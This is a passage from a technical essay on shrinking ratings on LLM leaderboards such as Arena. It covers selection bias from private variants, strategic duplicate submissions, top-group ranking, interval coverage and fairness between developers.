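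Shrinkage would also matter at 1,000 votes if the spread were narrower. With the spread of 0.11 estimated earlier from Arena's top 100 models, a rating would keep only 75% of its distance from that group's average.

Instead of shrinking ratings, Arena withholds a model's rating until it has enough votes. This requires no assumption about the spread, and it avoids publishing a number that mostly reflects the prior. But users have no rating for the model in the meantime. If they guess that an unlisted model is average, their typical error is 87 Elo points, compared with 54 for a shrunk rating based on 25 comparisons.

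Shrinkage can't replace many votes. At σ = 0.5 the prior adds only as much information as 16 comparisons, so a board that wants the accuracy of 1,000 unshrunk votes still needs 984. To list a model much earlier, the board has to accept a less accurate rating. It should mark that rating as preliminary, because a shrunk rating near the average can mean either that the model is average or that it has few votes.

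### Choosing the luckiest private variant

Developers can test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under code names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only the version a company releases can appear on the public leaderboard. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They argue that choosing the best-scoring variant inflates the published rating. Several of them work at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena.

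Suppose a company tests ten identical variants with 1,000 votes each. Each score has a standard error of 11 points, and the highest of ten normal errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the best score is about 17 points too high on average. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes each, the same calculation gives 14 points. Arena estimated about 11 points for that case.

Singh and colleagues give larger but inconsistent figures. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary of findings, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. Helping a company find its better variants is part of a benchmark's job, so only the gain from luck is a bias. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require scores to vary by about 65 points, far more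 than the 11 points that luck produces at 1,000 votes, so most of the simulated gain would have to come from real differences.

Singh and colleagues also submitted the same Aya-Vision-8B model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so there is no evidence of a real difference. The gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. But the experiment was meant to show how far apart identical models can score by chance. A company that keeps the better of two such scores gains about 6 points on average.

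With σ = 0.5, shrinking toward the whole roster removes only 1.6% of the luck, or about 0.3 of the 17 points. The prior models the ten variants as independent draws from a diverse population, so shrinkage counts nearly all of their differences as differences in quality.

A separate spread for variants within one family works much better. If the variants are identical, the correct spread within the family is zero and every variant gets the family's average rating, which removes the whole bias. If their true ratings have a spread of 0.05 (9 points), the top-rated variant of ten lands about 22 points above the family average. Shrinking with that spread keeps 8 points as real improvement and removes the other 13 or so as luck. The leaderboard's operator would have to include the scores of unreleased variants. Outsiders can't do this unless Arena publishes those scores, as Singh and colleagues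 recommend.

New votes are a simpler remedy. If a leaderboard discards the private votes and rates the released model only on new ones, luck in private testing can't affect the published score. If it keeps 1,000 private votes and adds 2,000 new ones, the 17 points fall to about 6. In its reply, Arena said it planned to mark scores as provisional until there were 2,000 new votes, but only if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. Its current policy applies the preliminary label to any model tested anonymously before release.

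New votes don't help if a company publicly releases several copies of a model. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this benefits the company under maximum likelihood when the model has a realistic chance of coming first and there are enough models and votes. In simulations based on Arena's scores, some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. Shrinkage toward the roster wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't reorder copies that have the same number of votes.

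Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models before the results are known. A model's final score then can't exceed that of any model its developer ranked above it. A developer that submits two copies of a model has to choose in advance which one to rank first, and the other can't outscore it, so the second copy gives almost no advantage. The method can also give developers a reason to misreport their rankings. A company that cares mainly about the ranking of open-weight models might put its open model ahead of a better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open model's score.

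### Ranks and top groups

Whether to sort a leaderboard by shrunk ratings depends on its purpose. For picking a group such as the top 10%, *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) recommends ranking competitors by the posterior probability that each one belongs in that group. This gives the same order as the raw ratings when every competitor has the same sampling error. When errors differ, it can put two competitors in the opposite order from their shrunk ratings.

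The table reuses three records from an earlier example, with σ = 0.5. To be in the top 10% of the population, a model must be at least 0.64 above average. The probabilities use a normal approximation to each posterior.

| Record | Shrunk rating (Elo points) | Chance of being in the top 10% | Chance of being in the top 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,625 of 2,500 | 107 | 27% | over 99% |
| 18 of 25 | 95 | 38% | 74% |
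| 5 of 5 | 83 | 36% | 63% |

The established model has the highest shrunk rating but the lowest chance of being in the top 10%, because our estimate of its strength is fairly precise and just below the cutoff. The two newcomers are therefore better first choices for someone looking for an exceptional model to test further, though the established model is better for someone who needs a reliably good one.

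Estimating ranks is a separate problem. In *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021), Gu and Koenker explain that a model's average rank over the posterior minimizes the expected squared error. This average is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other model is better. Suppose the first two models in the table belong to a roster of 100, and the other 98 have known strengths that follow the prior. The established model's average rank is about 12th and the newcomer's about 19th. Treating the newcomer's shrunk rating as exact would put it 15th or 16th. The newcomer could fall more places than it could rise, so uncertainty lowers its expected position.

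Shrinkage often changes the order very little. In Gu and Koenker's simulations of 100 players, shrinkage and maximum likelihood recovered the true order about equally well when players met at random. Shrinkage did modestly better when players mostly met opponents of similar ability. In a ranking of academic journals by citations, their shrinkage method swapped only two of the top ten. Even when the order barely changes, shrinkage can make predictions much better, as it did in baseball, because it corrects the size of the gaps between ratings.

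No method can reliably identify a top group from very noisy data. Gu and Koenker find that when the sampling error is about as large as the true spread, a competitor selected for the top group has only about an even chance of belonging there, even if the selection rule uses the exact prior. The sampling error equals the true spread σ after 16 comparisons per model if σ = 0.5, and after about 330 if σ = 0.11.

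### What the intervals guarantee

A shrunk rating has a narrower interval than a raw one. With σ = 0.5 and 25 comparisons, the 95% margin falls from ±136 Elo points to ±106. The raw interval contains the true rating about 95% of the time for any given model, but the shrunk interval does so only on average over models drawn from the prior. It contains the true rating 99% of the time for a model of average strength and 82% of the time for a model 1.0 (2σ) above average.

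The intervals' average coverage is not guaranteed if the leaderboard uses the wrong spread. If the true spread is 1 and the leaderboard uses 0.5, the intervals contain the true rating only 82% of the time across the roster. Intervals based on a single estimate of the spread, σ, also ignore the uncertainty in that estimate, which Phelan and Whelan's sampling method accounts for.

When the prior is right, shrunk intervals keep their stated coverage even for the models at the top. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes how sorting by score biases the score at every position, and corrects this by resampling. Suppose 20 models with a true spread of 0.5 each get 25 comparisons. The highest raw rating averages 208 points above the mean, but the true rating of the model that earned it averages only 127. Its raw 95% interval contains the true rating a little over 80% of the time. Its shrunk rating also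 averages 127, and the shrunk interval still has 95% coverage because the posterior already accounts for how surprising a high score is.

Rank intervals need more care, whether or not the ratings are shrunk. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes marginal coverage, which applies to each model separately, from simultaneous coverage, which applies to all models at once. Marginal coverage isn't enough if someone picks a model to discuss after seeing the ranking. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own intervals. Arena's rank spreads combine separate 95% intervals for more than 400 models, so about 20 of those intervals should miss the true score.

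Comparing separate intervals also requires a larger gap than necessary to distinguish a single pair of models. If each model has 1,000 votes, their intervals stop overlapping at a gap of about 43 points, but an interval for the difference between them would exclude zero at about 30. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore builds rank intervals from intervals for the differences. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) does this for all pairs simultaneously, and certifies that a model is in the top k only if its worst possible rank is k or better.

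A leaderboard shouldn't simply put shrunk intervals into Arena's rank formula, because the formula could then rank a new model below an established one before anyone had voted on it. At σ = 0.5, a model with no votes would have an interval of ±170 points around the average, so it would rank below an established model whose lower limit was 180 points above average.

### Fairness between developers

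Under a common prior, two models with the same record against the same opponents get the same rating, whoever made them. This satisfies Whelan's requirement that competitors be interchangeable, but the prior also pulls down the ratings of strong newcomers.

Shrinking also favors strong models that the leaderboard samples more often. Singh and colleagues found that the highest daily sampling rate between January and March 2025 was 34% for models from Google and OpenAI, but 3.3% for models from Reka, a small startup. Suppose two equally good models are 0.6 above average, one with 300 comparisons and the other with 30. With σ = 0.5, shrinking would rate the first about 31 Elo points higher on average. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. Its current policy usually gives public models an equal chance of selection, with some adjustments. Shrinking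 ratings is an extra reason to give new models more comparisons until they catch up.

A prior for each developer, like the family priors discussed earlier, may predict a new model's rating better than a common prior, but a weak release could then be rated too high for weeks because its predecessors were strong. A business choosing a model for its own use may accept this, since it only wants the best prediction. On a public leaderboard, where a high rank can bring customers and investment, the common prior is easier to defend. The operator could still publish a developer-based forecast separately from the ranking.

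### What to publish

Readers need both the raw and the shrunk rating to see how much of a model's position comes from its votes. An unbeaten model's raw rating is infinite, so the leaderboard should show its wins and losses instead. Glickman cautions that penalties on large ratings can obscure how the ratings relate to the likelihood of the results.

The leaderboard should show each rating with its number of votes and its sampling error. It should also state the average it shrinks ratings toward, the value of σ, the earlier round and models it used to estimate σ, and whether it subtracted sampling error from that estimate. If any votes came from private testing, it should report how many there were and how many variants the developer tested.

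The sample output in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* documentation lists ratings and variances for ten leading models from 2025. The variances range from 9 to 66, which means sampling errors of about 3 to 8 points. If the average rating is 1,000 and errors are independent, shrinking these ratings with a spread σ of 0.5 doesn't change their order. The first swap occurs when σ falls below about 0.32, or 56 Elo points, where DeepSeek R1 passes a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that was 0.3 Elo points ahead. A leaderboard could publish the same check for its top models, so that readers know which positions depend on the choice of σ.
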